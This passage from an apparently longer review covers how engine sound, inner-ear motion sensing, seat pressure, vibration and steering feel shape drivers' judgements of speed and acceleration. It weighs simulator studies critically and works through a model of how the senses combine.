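Without sound, people drove faster than asked and their speed varied more, especially at 70 mph. The evidence for the extra variation is stronger, because a direct comparison found a difference between the silent drive and the drive with sound but no speedometer. For average speed, Merat and Jamson report only that the three drives differed overall. One of the three included a speedometer, so that test alone does not show how much of the difference came from sound.

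The largest effect comes from a computer game that 48 people played with a steering wheel and pedals. Hellier and colleagues asked them to drive "as you would in reality", each with one of four levels of engine noise. Average speeds were 68.5 mph with no engine noise, 59.8 mph at 65 decibels, 41.5 mph at 75 and 41.1 mph at 85. A second experiment used a different game, and 24 people each drove at four noise levels. The effect was much smaller, with speeds of 70.9 mph without engine noise and 65.2 mph at 80 decibels. Drivers also left the road or hit something less often with the louder engine, with an average violation score of 10.4 against 18.6.

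The second experiment gives a better estimate of the effect because it compared each person with themselves. Men drove about 25 mph faster than women in that experiment, so small groups of different people can easily have different average speeds. However, Hellier and colleagues found that the effect of sound in the first experiment remained after they allowed for age or sex.

The players in the first experiment could see a speedometer, so they did not need to judge speed by ear. Hellier and colleagues suggest that the sound changed which speed felt appropriate. This is different from misjudging speed, so a more visible speedometer would not correct it. As in other simulators, the lack of danger may also have encouraged people to drive fast. The silent group rated their drive as less comfortable than the other groups did, although carmakers commonly reduce noise to improve comfort.

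### Which sound matters

Silencing a simulator removes engine, tyre and wind noise all at once, which doesn't happen in a real car. Denjean and colleagues separated these sources in an experiment with 24 drivers at the carmaker PSA Peugeot Citroën. Drivers in a fixed-base simulator accelerated to 70 or 90 km/h with the speedometer hidden, then tried to hold that speed. They heard all three sources, only tyres and wind, or nothing. The engine added little to the overall noise level, so any benefit from hearing it probably came from the information in the sound.

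Drivers exceeded the target speed in every condition, by about twice as much in silence as with sound. When only the engine sound was removed, they drove slightly slower and so came closer to the target, a statistically significant difference. Denjean and colleagues had expected the opposite. Prpic and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that people underestimate speed when engine sound is reduced or absent, but this experiment supports that conclusion only when tyre and wind noise are removed too.

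The engine sound did help drivers hold a steady speed. Their speed varied least with all three sounds, more with only tyres and wind, and most in silence. This is expected, since even a small change in speed shifts the engine's pitch. But the experiment favoured the engine sound, because drivers stayed in fourth gear, where pitch always tracked speed. They had also practised with engine sound until they could reach each target speed within 5 km/h five times in a row.

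A later simulator study by Sukegawa and colleagues, which Prpic and colleagues describe, also found that drivers kept a steadier speed with engine sound than with tyre and wind noise alone. The participants were 24 men, and the scene was a dashed white line with no buildings. With so little optic flow, they may have relied on sound more than drivers would on a real road.

### Two studies that later papers describe differently

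Some papers cite two older experiments as evidence that sound affects speed, while others cite them as evidence that it does not. McLane (1974) reported the first in a master's thesis, *The Influence of Motion and Audio Cues on Driver Performance*, and McLane and Wierwille (1975) reported it again in a journal article with the same title. Forty-eight students drove a simulator in six groups of eight, each group with a different set of cues. For the last seven minutes of a nine-minute drive, they tried to hold 70 mph with the speedometer in view, often in simulated wind gusts.

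One group drove without engine sound and the accompanying vibration, but still heard a recording of road and wind noise. Their speed typically strayed from 70 mph by 6.73 mph, compared with 5.21 mph for the group with every cue, but the difference was not statistically significant. With eight people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Drivers without engine sound also moved the accelerator back and forth about 19% more often, although McLane had doubts about using such counts to measure performance.

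The six groups taken together did differ significantly in how well they held their speed. The journal article's abstract reports only this overall result, that removing cues affected speed deviation. Merat and Jamson, and also Denjean and colleagues, say the experiment found no significant effect of sound, which agrees with the thesis. Hellier and colleagues, however, say removing engine noise made people drive about 3.2 km/h too fast. The deviation in the thesis counts driving too slowly as well as too fast, so the 1.5 mph (2.4 km/h) gap between the groups does not show that anyone drove faster.

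Horswill and McKenna (1999) showed people film shot from a moving car. According to Hellier and colleagues, those who heard less noise chose faster speeds and were worse at estimating speed. Prpic and colleagues also cite the study as showing that less sound leads to faster driving, as do Melman and colleagues. But Merat and Jamson say that changing the engine sound had no effect on estimates of speed, and Denjean and colleagues also report no significant effect. Sound might have affected people's choice of speed without affecting their estimates of it, but Hellier and colleagues report an effect on both. Because these accounts conflict, the study is weak support for either side.

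### How small a change people notice

Most of these experiments tested whether sound changes the speed people choose or perceive. Li and colleagues instead measured the smallest speed difference people could detect, using their forced-choice test with motorway clips. During each seven-second clip, the 30 participants heard a diesel car, an electric car or nothing through headphones. The speed difference shrank after two correct answers in a row and grew after each mistake. This procedure settles at the difference people judge correctly about 71% of the time.

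| Sound | Just-noticeable difference at 40 km/h | Just-noticeable difference at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Diesel car | 1.24 km/h (3.1%) | 1.93 km/h (1.9%) |
| Electric car | 1.19 km/h (3.0%) | 3.48 km/h (3.5%) |
| Silence | 2.72 km/h (6.8%) | 5.15 km/h (5.2%) |

At 40 km/h, people did equally well with diesel and electric sound and much worse in silence. At 100 km/h, performance differed across all three conditions, and people needed a change nearly twice as large with electric sound as with diesel.

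The results at 40 km/h are less reliable because Li and colleagues had to exclude many of them. The procedure failed to settle in 10 of the 90 runs, nine in silence and one with electric sound. Each failure came from a different person, and Li and colleagues dropped all the 40 km/h results from those ten people, then removed outliers. The reported statistics imply that only 15 people remained in the comparison at 40 km/h, and 26 at 100 km/h. Most of the people excluded at 40 km/h had struggled in silence, so the figure of 2.72 km/h probably understates how hard the silent task was. A sample of 15 could also miss a modest difference between diesel and electric sound, although the two averages were almost identical.

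Loudness alone does not explain the results well. The diesel sound was about 7 decibels louder than the electric sound at both speeds, which might have made changes easier to hear, but it gave no benefit at 40 km/h. Li and colleagues argue that people used pitch. At 100 km/h the diesel recording contained a clear tone near 140 Hz, which matches the firing frequency of a four-cylinder engine at about 4,200 rpm. The diesel recording had no clear tone at 40 km/h, and the electric recording had none at either speed.

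Part of Li and colleagues' calculation does not work for a car in a fixed gear. They use engine speeds of 4,350 rpm at 100 km/h and 4,383 rpm at 103 km/h, a rise of 0.8%. In one gear, a 3% increase in road speed would raise the engine speed by 3%, to about 4,480 rpm. The average threshold of 1.93 km/h would then correspond to a 1.9% change in pitch, rather than the 0.5% they calculated. This larger change is easier to hear, so pitch remains a plausible explanation, but people's speed thresholds match the finest pitch differences they can hear less closely than Li and colleagues suggest.

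An engine speed of 4,350 rpm is also unusually high for a diesel car at 100 km/h. Many diesels run at about 2,000 rpm in top gear at that speed, which gives a firing frequency of 67 Hz. Drivers may find that lower tone harder to hear above the tyres and wind, so the advantage over an electric car could be smaller in ordinary cruising.

The participants did not drive, and they could have done the diesel task at 100 km/h without looking at the screen by choosing the clip with the higher note. The result therefore shows that engine sound can reveal small differences in speed, but not that drivers use it so precisely. On the road, speed may drift over minutes, so a driver would have to remember the earlier pitch while steering and watching traffic. The test was also coarse at 100 km/h, because it changed the speed difference in steps of at least 2 km/h, which is more than the average threshold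 with diesel sound. Most participants were engineering students aged 20 to 25, and almost none had driven an electric car.

In another experiment that Prpic and colleagues describe, people seriously underestimated a speed of 120 km/h, and their estimates improved when the experimenters removed all sound below 600 Hz. This would also remove the diesel tone that Li and colleagues consider useful, but the two results may be compatible. Removing low frequencies might make the car seem faster, which would correct the bias, and still make small changes in speed harder to notice.

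### Electric cars and artificial engine sound

Most electric cars have a single fixed gear, so the motor's pitch is proportional to road speed from a standstill. In principle this makes it a better guide to speed than the pitch of a combustion engine, but the motor is quiet and its tones are often high. Münder, Vitale and Carbon (2025), in *Back to the future*, explain that electric cars are quieter overall, and that people notice other noises that a combustion engine would have masked. Some of these noises can annoy the driver.

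Many manufacturers add sound through the cabin speakers. Münder and colleagues describe three approaches: imitating a combustion engine, refining the natural sound of the electric motor, and inventing a new sound. They asked 83 people to rate sounds of accelerating cars, ranging from familiar engine noise to abstract musical textures, on qualities such as how much they liked them and how innovative they seemed. The listeners sat in a laboratory and did not judge speed, so the sounds they liked may not help drivers judge what the car is doing.

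Melman and colleagues tested artificial engine sound with 32 drivers aged 19 to 35, who each drove the same 8.1 km route in a fixed-base simulator under five conditions. The simulated car was electric, with one gear, but played a recording of a petrol Volkswagen Golf. The recording played faster as speed or motor torque rose. In the artificial-sound condition, the imaginary engine revved higher, so the same change in speed produced a larger change in pitch. The ordinary condition also had some engine sound, so the comparison was between two strengths of it.

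On bends, the standard deviation of speed fell from 8.91 km/h with the ordinary sound to 7.71 km/h with the enhanced one. Average speed hardly changed, at 81.4 and 81.7 km/h. On the straight, the enhanced sound made no difference to how steadily people drove. A display showed drivers their speed throughout, and Melman and colleagues suggest that they relied on sound in bends because steering left them less time to look at the display.

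They interpret the steadier speed as better control. But good drivers also vary their speed in bends, and this route had bends with radii of 100, 150 and 250 metres. The steadier speed could mean fewer unintended changes or less slowing for the tighter bends. Drivers also accelerated and braked more gently with the enhanced sound, which fits either explanation. Measuring how far each driver departed from a suitable speed for each bend would help distinguish them.

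The artificial sound made the car seem sportier, raising its average rating from 1.72 to 2.78 out of 5, but didn't make people drive faster. A simulated car with more power and a sportier sound scored 3.91, and drivers averaged 125 km/h in it along the straight, compared with about 115 km/h in the car with artificial sound.

Melman and colleagues also changed the accelerator so that the same pedal movement produced more torque. With the pedal 27% down, the motor delivered 49% of its maximum torque instead of 15%. People pulled away harder during the first second but soon pressed the pedal less, and their average speed did not change significantly. They barely seemed to notice the new setting, though they lifted off the accelerator more often on bends, probably because they had pressed it too far. The simulator stayed still, so they could hear and see the stronger acceleration but could not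 feel it.

### Problems with the methods

Prpic and colleagues argue that researchers have not studied sound systematically enough to explain which parts of it help drivers. Many papers do not describe the sounds in enough detail for others to repeat the test, or state how much of the sound came from the engine, the tyres and the wind. Some also omit details of the road scene, which may affect how much people rely on sound.

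They also warn against treating moving and fixed-base simulators as equivalent. Drivers in Merat and Jamson's study could feel some of the car's motion, while drivers in Denjean and colleagues' study could not. Nobody has established whether motion makes sound less important for judging speed or adds a separate benefit.

In the five simulator studies that Prpic and colleagues list, men made up between 56% and 100% of the participants, and most participants were young. None justified its sample size with a power analysis, which calculates in advance how many people a study needs to detect an effect of a given size. Prpic and colleagues also say that none reported effect sizes, but Merat and Jamson did. The small samples are a larger problem than the reporting, because a dozen people can give only a rough estimate of how much sound changes speed.

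Prpic and colleagues propose testing new electric-car sounds in stages. Listeners would first rate comfort, then compare film clips to reveal any bias in perceived speed. Researchers would then try the sounds in a simulator and finally in real cars. Electric cars make the road stage much easier than it was, because researchers can play different engine sounds in the same moving car. Such tests could also include music and conversation, which can mask engine sound. Hellier and colleagues left out such distractions, and say the effect of engine noise during a phone call, a conversation or a long drive is unknown.

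## Feeling acceleration through the inner ear, the body and the controls

Drivers can see and hear that a car is moving at a steady speed, but the forces they feel come mostly from changes in speed or direction. Going from 25 to 70 mph in fifteen seconds on the slip road takes an average acceleration of 1.3 m/s². The car must push a 75 kg driver with about 100 newtons to accelerate them at that rate, roughly the weight of a 10 kg suitcase. The driver senses this push in the inner ear, the skin and the muscles, and feels other forces through the steering wheel and pedals.

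### How the inner ear senses acceleration

The vestibular system has five organs in each ear. Two otolith organs, the utricle and the saccule, sense linear acceleration, and three semicircular canals sense rotation. *The Vestibular System*, a chapter of the textbook Principles of Neural Science, explains how they work. The utricle, which responds mainly to horizontal movement, is a sac about 3 mm long with some 30,000 hair cells. Their hairs stand in a jelly-like sheet, and thousands of calcium carbonate crystals on top make the sheet heavier than the fluid around it. When a car pulls away, the utricle responds in this order:

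1. The seat pushes the driver's body forwards, and the skull moves with it.
2. The heavy sheet lags behind because of its inertia, so it slides slightly backwards over the hair cells.
3. The sliding bends the hairs. Cells whose hairs bend towards the tallest hair make their nerve fibres fire faster, and cells whose hairs bend the other way make them fire more slowly.
4. The cells face in many directions, so the pattern of faster and slower firing depends on the direction of the acceleration.
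5. When the car stops gaining speed, the sheet springs back and the nerve fibres return to their resting rate.

An organ that works by inertia cannot detect a steady speed. On a smooth, straight road at a constant 70 mph, the sheet in the inner ear lies where it would in a parked car. The brain could in principle work out the speed by adding up past accelerations, but the errors would add up too. A constant error of 0.05 m/s² would put the estimate wrong by less than 2 mph after fifteen seconds and by 13 mph after two minutes. Drivers can therefore judge a recent change in speed from felt acceleration better than they can judge the speed itself.

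This limit may explain why two groups of experiments disagree. *Internal models in active self-motion estimation* reports that people steering a moving platform learned how it responded from felt motion alone, even when the response changed from trial to trial. Stavropoulos and colleagues had earlier found that people steered inaccurately without vision. The platform in those earlier experiments moved at a nearly constant speed, which would have given the otoliths little to detect. People in the newer experiments also got feedback on their performance after each trial, so the type of motion may not be the only reason for the difference.

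Bends are an exception, because a car turning at a steady speed is still changing direction. Its sideways acceleration is *v*²/*r*, where *v* is the speed and *r* the radius of the bend, so it grows faster than the speed does. On a bend with a radius of 60 m, it is 3.0 m/s² at 30 mph and 5.3 m/s² at 40 mph. The driver feels this acceleration throughout the bend. Nash and colleagues cite several studies in which drivers slowed down to limit sideways acceleration in corners.

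### How the inner ear senses turning

The semicircular canals are three fluid-filled loops at roughly right angles to one another. A flexible, jelly-like partition called the cupula stretches across each one, with hair cells at its base. When the head starts to turn, the canal turns with it, but the fluid lags behind and presses on the cupula, which bends the hairs. Principles of Neural Science compares this to gently twisting a cup of coffee. At first the coffee stays almost still while the cup turns around it. If the cup keeps turning, the coffee catches up, and when the cup stops, the coffee keeps moving.

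The comparison is inexact because the fluid in a canal, unlike coffee, cannot circulate freely. Rabbitt (2018), in *Semicircular canal biomechanics in health and disease*, explains that the cupula seals the canal, so the fluid moves only tiny distances. In toadfish, whose canals are similar in size to those of humans, turning the head back and forth at up to 10° per second moved the cupula by about a thousandth of a millimetre. During steady rotation, the stretched cupula slowly pushes the fluid back and returns to rest. In toadfish, the displacement took an average of 36 seconds to fall to 37% of its starting value (the time constant), though many nerve fibres stop responding sooner.

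Most bends last only a few seconds, and the canals indicate well how fast the car is turning over that time. On a long spiral ramp in a car park, the signal fades while the car is still turning. When the ramp ends, the fluid pushes the cupula the other way, and the driver may briefly feel a turn in the opposite direction.

### Why a slow tilt feels like acceleration

Gravity also pulls on the crystals in the otolith organs. If a person leans back, the heavy sheet that holds the crystals slides towards the back of the head, as it does when a car accelerates forwards. *The Otolith Organs* (2001), in the textbook *Neuroscience*, gives this as the reason some tilts and accelerations feel the same in the dark or with the eyes closed.

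Tilting a stationary seat back by an angle θ pushes the sitter into it as hard as an acceleration *a* does when sin θ = *a*/*g*, where *g* is 9.8 m/s², the acceleration due to gravity. The slip road's 1.3 m/s² matches a tilt of about 8°. Hills could cause the same confusion, because climbing a 5% gradient at a steady speed presses the driver into the seat as much as accelerating at 0.5 m/s² on a level road. Drivers can usually see the difference. The canals can also help, since a tilt involves rotation and a straight acceleration does not, but they miss the rotation if it is slow enough.

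Moving-base simulators depend on this. Lilljebjörn, Kharrazi and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of motion cueing on longitudinal acceleration perception in a driving simulator*, used a cabin on a track with 7.5 m of travel. If the cabin copied a truck accelerating at 1.4 m/s², it would reach the end in 3.3 seconds. The control software therefore slides the cabin along the track to reproduce the sudden onset of acceleration and tilts it backwards to reproduce the sustained push.

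The software tilts the cabin by at most 3° per second, a rate most people are thought not to notice. The cabin therefore takes at least 2.7 seconds to reach the 8.2° that corresponds to 1.4 m/s², and sliding has to provide much of the push until then. The cabin must also return to its starting position without a noticeable tug. In two of the three settings that Lilljebjörn and colleagues tested, the software also reduced all accelerations to 70% of their real strength. This saves space and avoids false sensations, but it may make small differences harder to feel.

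### Pressure from the seat and belts

The driver's skin, joints and muscles sense acceleration too. The seat presses on the back when the car speeds up, the belt presses on the chest under hard braking, and the side of the seat presses on the ribs and thighs in a bend. Neck muscles tighten to keep the head upright.

It is unclear how much these sensations add to those from the inner ear. Nash and colleagues cite one study in which people with damaged vestibular systems detected motion about as well as healthy people, which suggests that the body can largely compensate. In another, people with vestibular damage had significantly higher thresholds for detecting four kinds of movement. The body's contribution may depend on the movement and on how firmly the seat holds the person.

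In *Assessing the contribution of active somatosensory stimulation to self-acceleration perception* (2021), Bruschetta, de Winkel and colleagues fitted a moving-base simulator with air bladders in the seat that pressed on the body and an actuator that tightened the belts in proportion to the simulated acceleration. Ten people wearing virtual-reality headsets rode as passengers through bends or braking manoeuvres, with the system on in one session and off in another. They rated the strength of single manoeuvres and said which of two was stronger.

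With the extra pressure, ratings rose about 1.3 times as steeply with braking strength, but bends did not feel stronger. People were better at telling different strengths apart in both braking and cornering. The fitted curves imply that the just-noticeable difference fell from about 0.28 to 0.19 m/s² for braking at 2 m/s², and from 0.57 to 0.29 m/s² for cornering at 5.2 m/s². These are the simulated car's accelerations, and the platform itself moved less.

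All ten people said that the system made the simulation more realistic. It is less certain that they felt acceleration more precisely, because they could have used the belt's tightness as a gauge, just as they might have used a light that grew brighter with acceleration. Bruschetta and colleagues acknowledge that people may have processed the pressure separately, but think this unlikely because nearly everyone found it a natural addition to the motion.

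The analysis also excluded one person, who was confused by the pressure and did worse with it. That left four people for braking and six for cornering, including one who did both. Since nobody drove, the experiment doesn't show whether the added pressure would improve control.

### Vibration

A driver can feel a steady speed on a straight road mainly through vibration. Joints 5 m apart in a concrete road produce six thumps a second at 30 m/s and three at 15 m/s. A slightly unbalanced wheel with a circumference of 2 m shakes the steering wheel 15 times a second at 30 m/s. The engine also shakes the seat and gear lever, at a rate that rises with engine speed. Coarse asphalt and gravel produce rougher vibration than smooth asphalt.

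Like tyre noise, these vibrations vary in strength with the road as well as the speed. What drivers feel is also hard to separate from what they hear, because the same source often produces both. McLane, for example, removed engine sound and engine vibration together, so the change in speed control, which was not statistically significant, could have come from losing either one.

### What the steering wheel and pedals reveal

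Sensors in the muscles and tendons of the arms detect the angle of the steering wheel and the effort needed to hold it. Experienced drivers can use this effort to judge how the tyres are gripping the road, according to Nash and colleagues.

In a bend, the front tyres push the car sideways. This force usually acts a few centimetres behind the axis about which the wheels steer, so it tends to straighten them, and the driver feels this as torque in the steering wheel. A 1,500 kg car taking the 60 m bend at 40 mph needs about 4,000 newtons of sideways force from its front tyres. If that force acts 4 cm behind the steering axis, the torque is 160 newton metres. Steering gear with a ratio of 16 to 1 reduces this to 10 newton metres at the steering wheel, before any power assistance.

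The torque normally grows as the car corners harder. But near the limit of grip, the rear of each tyre's contact area begins to slide and the centre of the sideways force moves forwards. If the tyres now push with 4,500 newtons only 2 cm behind the axis, the torque at the steering wheel falls to 5.6 newton metres, so the wheel becomes lighter even though the sideways force has increased. On a wet road this happens at a lower cornering force, so a driver who feels the wheel become unexpectedly light can detect poor grip before the car runs wide.

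A drop that large should be easy to feel. Nash and colleagues used measurements by Newberry and colleagues to calculate that people notice a change in steering force of about 9.6%, plus a minimum of 0.45 newtons. But the steering system can mask smaller changes. In *Measurement and Modelling of Human Car Driving with Steering Torque Feedback*, Niu found that more friction in the steering made drivers in a fixed-base simulator control the car less well and rate its feel as worse. Power assistance also changes how torque from the tyres reaches the driver's hands, and steer-by-wire removes the mechanical connection.

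The pedals provide less information about the car. A conventional brake pedal pushes back harder as the braking pressure rises, and in many cars it pulses when the anti-lock system activates, which shows that the tyres have reached the limit of grip. The accelerator usually has only a spring behind it, so its position and resistance show how much power the driver has asked for. The driver has to see, hear or feel the car's response to judge how much power the car has delivered.

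### How small a difference people can feel

To measure the just-noticeable difference in acceleration, researchers usually have people experience two accelerations and say which was stronger. Lilljebjörn and colleagues compare their result with those of three earlier studies. Baumgartner and colleagues simulated full-throttle acceleration in a cabin on six moving legs, and Menig simulated a similar manoeuvre on a 10 m track. Naseri and Grant moved people back and forth in a flight simulator. The last column gives the just-noticeable difference as a percentage of the reference acceleration.

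| Study | Reference acceleration | Just-noticeable difference | Weber fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baumgartner and colleagues | 0.346 m/s² | 0.030 m/s² | 9% |
| Baumgartner and colleagues | 1.384 m/s² | 0.059 m/s² | 4% |
| Menig | 1.448 m/s² | 0.071 m/s² | 5% |
| Menig | 4.3 m/s² | 0.132 m/s² | 3% |
| Naseri and Grant | 0.5 m/s² | 0.05 m/s² | 10% |
| Naseri and Grant | 2.0 m/s² | 0.13 m/s² | 6.5% |
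| Lilljebjörn and colleagues | 1.4 m/s² | 0.076 m/s² | 5.4% |

The just-noticeable difference grows with the acceleration, but not in strict proportion. Baumgartner and colleagues fitted a straight line to their results that puts the difference at 0.02 m/s² plus 2.75% of the reference acceleration. Because the fixed part matters most at gentle accelerations, the line gives a Weber fraction of about 13% at 0.2 m/s², so drivers should be relatively poor at feeling differences between very gentle accelerations. In *Measuring acceleration perception with real-world, in-car data on a cable-robot simulator*, Kang, Yang and colleagues (2020) replayed recordings from real cars and also found that the just-noticeable difference depended on the acceleration.

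Lilljebjörn and colleagues recruited ten professional testers from a truck manufacturer, nine of whom finished. The testers pressed the accelerator to launch a simulated electric truck, which then accelerated in a preset way for about three seconds. A second launch was 4% to 12% stronger or weaker than the first, and the testers said which. Individual just-noticeable differences ranged from 1.7% to 8.6%. Eight of the nine tended to judge the second launch stronger when the two were equal, perhaps because their impression of the first had faded.

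The average of 5.4% is more reliable than the individual figures. Three testers had estimated thresholds below 4%, the smallest difference tested, so those estimates come from extending a fitted curve. The testers made only 20 comparisons with each motion setting, which Lilljebjörn and colleagues say was too few. One tester's estimate was 3.9% with one setting and 24% with another. The study found no average difference between the settings, but it could easily have missed one.

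Müller and colleagues (2013) measured the just-noticeable difference in a real car, which avoids the limits of a simulator. Lilljebjörn and colleagues value the realistic setting but criticise the procedure, which made the difference smaller after each correct answer and larger by the same amount after each mistake. This settles at the level where right and wrong answers are equally common. That works when people say whether they felt something, but in a forced choice they will be right half the time by guessing.

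The procedure therefore tends to drift towards differences that people cannot feel, and may make them seem more sensitive than they are. The final difference also depends on the size of the first one and the number of trials. Unequal steps solve the problem. If each mistake raises the difference three times as much as a correct answer lowers it, the steps balance when people are right 75% of the time. Lilljebjörn and colleagues used a ratio of two to one, which balances at 67%, and then estimated the 75% point from all the answers.

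A threshold of 5% would be small enough to matter to an ordinary driver. Adding a 75 kg passenger to a 1,500 kg car lowers its acceleration by about 5% if the engine pushes equally hard. On the slip road, that would leave the car roughly 2 mph slower after fifteen seconds. But the testers compared consecutive launches on an empty road, while a driver who picks up a passenger has to compare the car's acceleration with their memory of earlier drives.

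### Does feeling the motion improve driving?

There is good evidence that feeling the car move helps people steer, particularly when something unexpected pushes it off course. McLane tested this by removing motion as well as sound from a simulator whose platform could roll, turn and slide sideways. Eight students drove with all three movements, and another eight with none. Without motion, drivers strayed about a third further from the correct heading and from their position in the lane, and both differences were statistically significant.

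Removing only one of the three movements made little difference, with results ranging from 9% better to 5% worse. The remaining two may have been enough for drivers to tell that the car was drifting. Drivers with no motion also made 25% fewer steering corrections. McLane suggested that feeling the car move lets people correct errors too small to notice by sight.

Repa, Leucht and Wierwille (1982), in *The Effect of Simulator Motion on Driver Performance*, also found that motion helped people keep to their path, but with less activity at the controls. The number of corrections is therefore a poor measure of how well someone is driving. Their results suggested that motion matters more in more extreme manoeuvres.

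In *Visuoinertial and visual feedback in online steering control* (Liu, Cooke and colleagues, 2025), 22 people sat on a sled that could slide sideways and watched a cartoon car on a screen. An unpredictable disturbance pushed the car from side to side for two minutes at a time, and they turned a steering wheel to keep it centred on the road. Each person did the task both with the sled moving with the car and with the sled still.

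Without any steering, the typical error would have been 0.167 m. People reduced it to 0.13 m by sight alone and to 0.08 m when they could also feel the motion. Feeling the motion helped most with rapid disturbances, and the benefit did not shrink with practice. People may have steered harder partly because the movement of the sled was unpleasant, but the timing of their corrections also improved, which suggests they detected the disturbances sooner.

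Liu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to faster signals from the inner ear. In their model, they assumed delays of about 10 milliseconds for felt motion and 120 for vision, a difference close to the 0.12 seconds that motion saved in the wind-gust experiment described earlier. But the delay they assumed for felt motion is similar to that of an eye reflex, and conscious perception can take much longer. Nash and colleagues cite an experiment in which people took 335 milliseconds to press a button after feeling a movement and only 235 after seeing one. In studies of pilots continuously controlling an aircraft, delays were generally shorter for felt motion (50–230 milliseconds) than for vision (180–320). Liu and colleagues' model also matched people's timing less well when the sled moved than when it stayed still.

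The evidence that motion helps drivers control speed is weaker. McLane's drivers strayed 24% further from 70 mph without motion, but the difference was not statistically significant. The platform couldn't move forwards or backwards, so even the group with full motion never felt the car speed up or slow down. Pandi (2018) gave people different combinations of sight, sound and motion and asked them to hold a constant speed, stay in lane and slow for speed bumps. Extra cues helped, especially in dark and stormy conditions. However, sound was particularly effective, and the task combined steering with speed control.

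The most realistic motion is not always the most useful. The truck testers generally preferred settings that relied more on sliding the cabin than tilting it, but these settings did not make them better at detecting differences. Jamson (2010) varied how quickly a simulator tilted to reproduce braking. People found the motion most realistic when the cabin tilted too slowly for them to notice, but they braked better when it tilted faster. A faster tilt produces the sustained force of braking sooner, which may help drivers adjust the pedal even if they can tell the cabin is rotating.

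## How the senses combine, and what losing one costs

A driver on a slip road gets several estimates of the same speed at once, from the moving scene, the engine note and the noise of the tyres and wind. These rarely agree exactly, because the same speed gives each sense a slightly different impression from one moment to the next. The standard account is that the brain averages the estimates and gives more weight to the more reliable ones. According to Ernst (2006), the average can be more reliable than any single estimate, and when one sense fails or deteriorates, another can take its place.

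### Weighting by reliability

Let *s*₁ be the speed a driver would judge from sight alone and *s*₂ the speed from sound alone, with variances σ₁² and σ₂². The variance measures how widely repeated judgements of the same speed scatter, and reliability is one divided by the variance. The combined estimate is:

*s* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂, where *w*₁ = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²) and *w*₂ = 1 − *w*₁

If the errors of the two senses are independent, the variance of the average is *w*₁²σ₁² + *w*₂²σ₂². The weights above make this as small as possible, and substituting them gives the combined variance σ²:

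1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²

The cues' reliabilities add together. If sight and sound each have a standard deviation of 4 km/h, they get equal weight and the combined standard deviation is 2.8 km/h. If sound's standard deviation is 8 km/h instead, sound gets only 20% of the weight and the combined standard deviation is 3.6 km/h. Losing a poor cue therefore reduces precision only slightly if a good one remains.

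### A worked example

The thresholds that Li and colleagues measured with film clips at 100 km/h can illustrate the model. A just-noticeable difference is proportional to the standard deviation, so it can replace σ in the formula. Suppose the silent condition (5.15 km/h) represents sight alone and the diesel condition (1.93 km/h) represents sight and sound combined. The reliability of sound is then 1/1.93² − 1/5.15² = 0.231, which corresponds to a threshold of 1/√0.231, or about 2.1 km/h, for sound alone. The total reliability is 1/1.93² = 0.268, so sound has 86% of the weight.

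| Cabin sound | Measured threshold | Implied threshold for sound alone | Implied weight of sound | Implied weight of sight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel car | 1.93 km/h | 2.1 km/h | 86% | 14% |
| Electric car | 3.48 km/h | 4.7 km/h | 54% | 46% |
| Silence | 5.15 km/h | – | 0% | 100% |

The last three columns are hypothetical and assume that people combined the cues optimally, that neither cue was biased and that the errors in sight and sound were independent. The participants were not driving. Their silent condition removed every noise, so "sound" here means everything audible in the cabin. A real driver would also feel vibration, which would reduce the weight given to sight and sound.

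Li and colleagues did not test sound without the picture, so their results cannot show whether people combined the two cues or relied on the better one. The threshold for diesel sound alone would be 2.1 km/h if people combined the cues and 1.93 km/h if they used only the better one, a difference too small for their test to detect. Testing electric sound alone would make the distinction clearer, because its threshold would be 4.7 km/h if people combined the cues and about 3.5 km/h if they used only the better one.

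Even in this one task, the weight of sight would range from 14% to 100% depending on the sound, which is another problem for the "90% visual" claim.

### Poorer resolution and bias

If both cues are unbiased, the model predicts that losing one makes a driver's estimates vary more but leaves their average correct. A driver trying to hold 100 km/h in a silent car would stray further above and below it, but wouldn't go faster on average. The model alone therefore doesn't explain why a quiet car should seem slower.

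One way to explain this is with a prior, an expectation about speed that the brain combines with sensory information. If people expect slow movement, the prior lowers their speed estimates more when the senses are less reliable. Suppose the prior centres on 0 km/h with a standard deviation of 30 km/h. A sensory estimate of 100 km/h with a standard deviation of 3 km/h would fall to 99 km/h. If losing sound raised the sensory standard deviation to 8 km/h, the same ratio as between the diesel and silent thresholds, the estimate would fall to 93 km/h.

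Senna, Parise and Ernst (2015), in *Hearing in slow-motion*, found a bias of this kind in hearing. Nine people sat inside a ring of eight loudspeakers, heard two sounds circle their heads and said which moved faster. Background noise made some sounds harder to follow, while overall loudness stayed the same. A sound in loud background noise had to circle at about 51 revolutions per minute to seem as fast as a clearer one at 45. The noise also raised the just-noticeable difference from 4.7 to 7 revolutions per minute. But these listeners sat still while a sound moved around them, so the result may not apply to car noise, which moves with the driver.

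Some of the driving evidence does not fit a slow-speed prior. Without engine sound, drivers in Denjean and colleagues' simulator held their speed less steadily but drove slightly slower. In the masked-dot experiments, hiding part of the view changed perceived speed without reliably changing the just-noticeable difference.

A quieter sound could also cause bias by acting as evidence of a lower speed. In *Auditory feedback influences perceived driving speeds*, Horswill and Plooy made the cabin noise 5 decibels quieter than normal but still audible. The electric car that Li and colleagues used was about 10 decibels louder at 100 km/h than at 40, so the same cut at 100 km/h would make it about as loud as it normally is at 63 km/h. Even if loudness had only 10% of the weight, the combined estimate would fall to about 96 km/h. This bias should disappear as the driver gets used to the car, but a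 slow-speed prior would continue to affect a driver whose cues were less reliable.

Sound may also correct an error in what people see. In *Multisensory Processing in Simulated Driving*, Pandi (2018) asked people to hold 80 km/h without a speedometer, with each combination of cues in turn. One group of 68 drove in clear weather, and another 65 drove in a dark storm with the side windows almost completely obscured. The table gives their average speed, with the standard deviation of speed in brackets.

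| Cues available | Clear weather | Storm |
|---|---|---|
| Sight | 103.1 km/h (6.23) | 113.2 km/h (6.23) |
| Sight and motion | 102.4 km/h (6.50) | 111.7 km/h (6.45) |
| Sight and engine sound | 91.0 km/h (4.82) | 94.1 km/h (4.20) |
| All three | 90.7 km/h (4.69) | 96.6 km/h (4.25) |

Engine sound brought drivers closer to 80 km/h and made their speed steadier. Adding it to sight lowered average speed by 12 km/h in clear weather and 19 km/h in the storm. The larger drop in the storm would fit the idea that people rely more on sound when they see less well. However, drivers with sight alone kept their speed equally steady in both kinds of weather, so the storm may have biased their visual estimates of speed more than it made them noisier.

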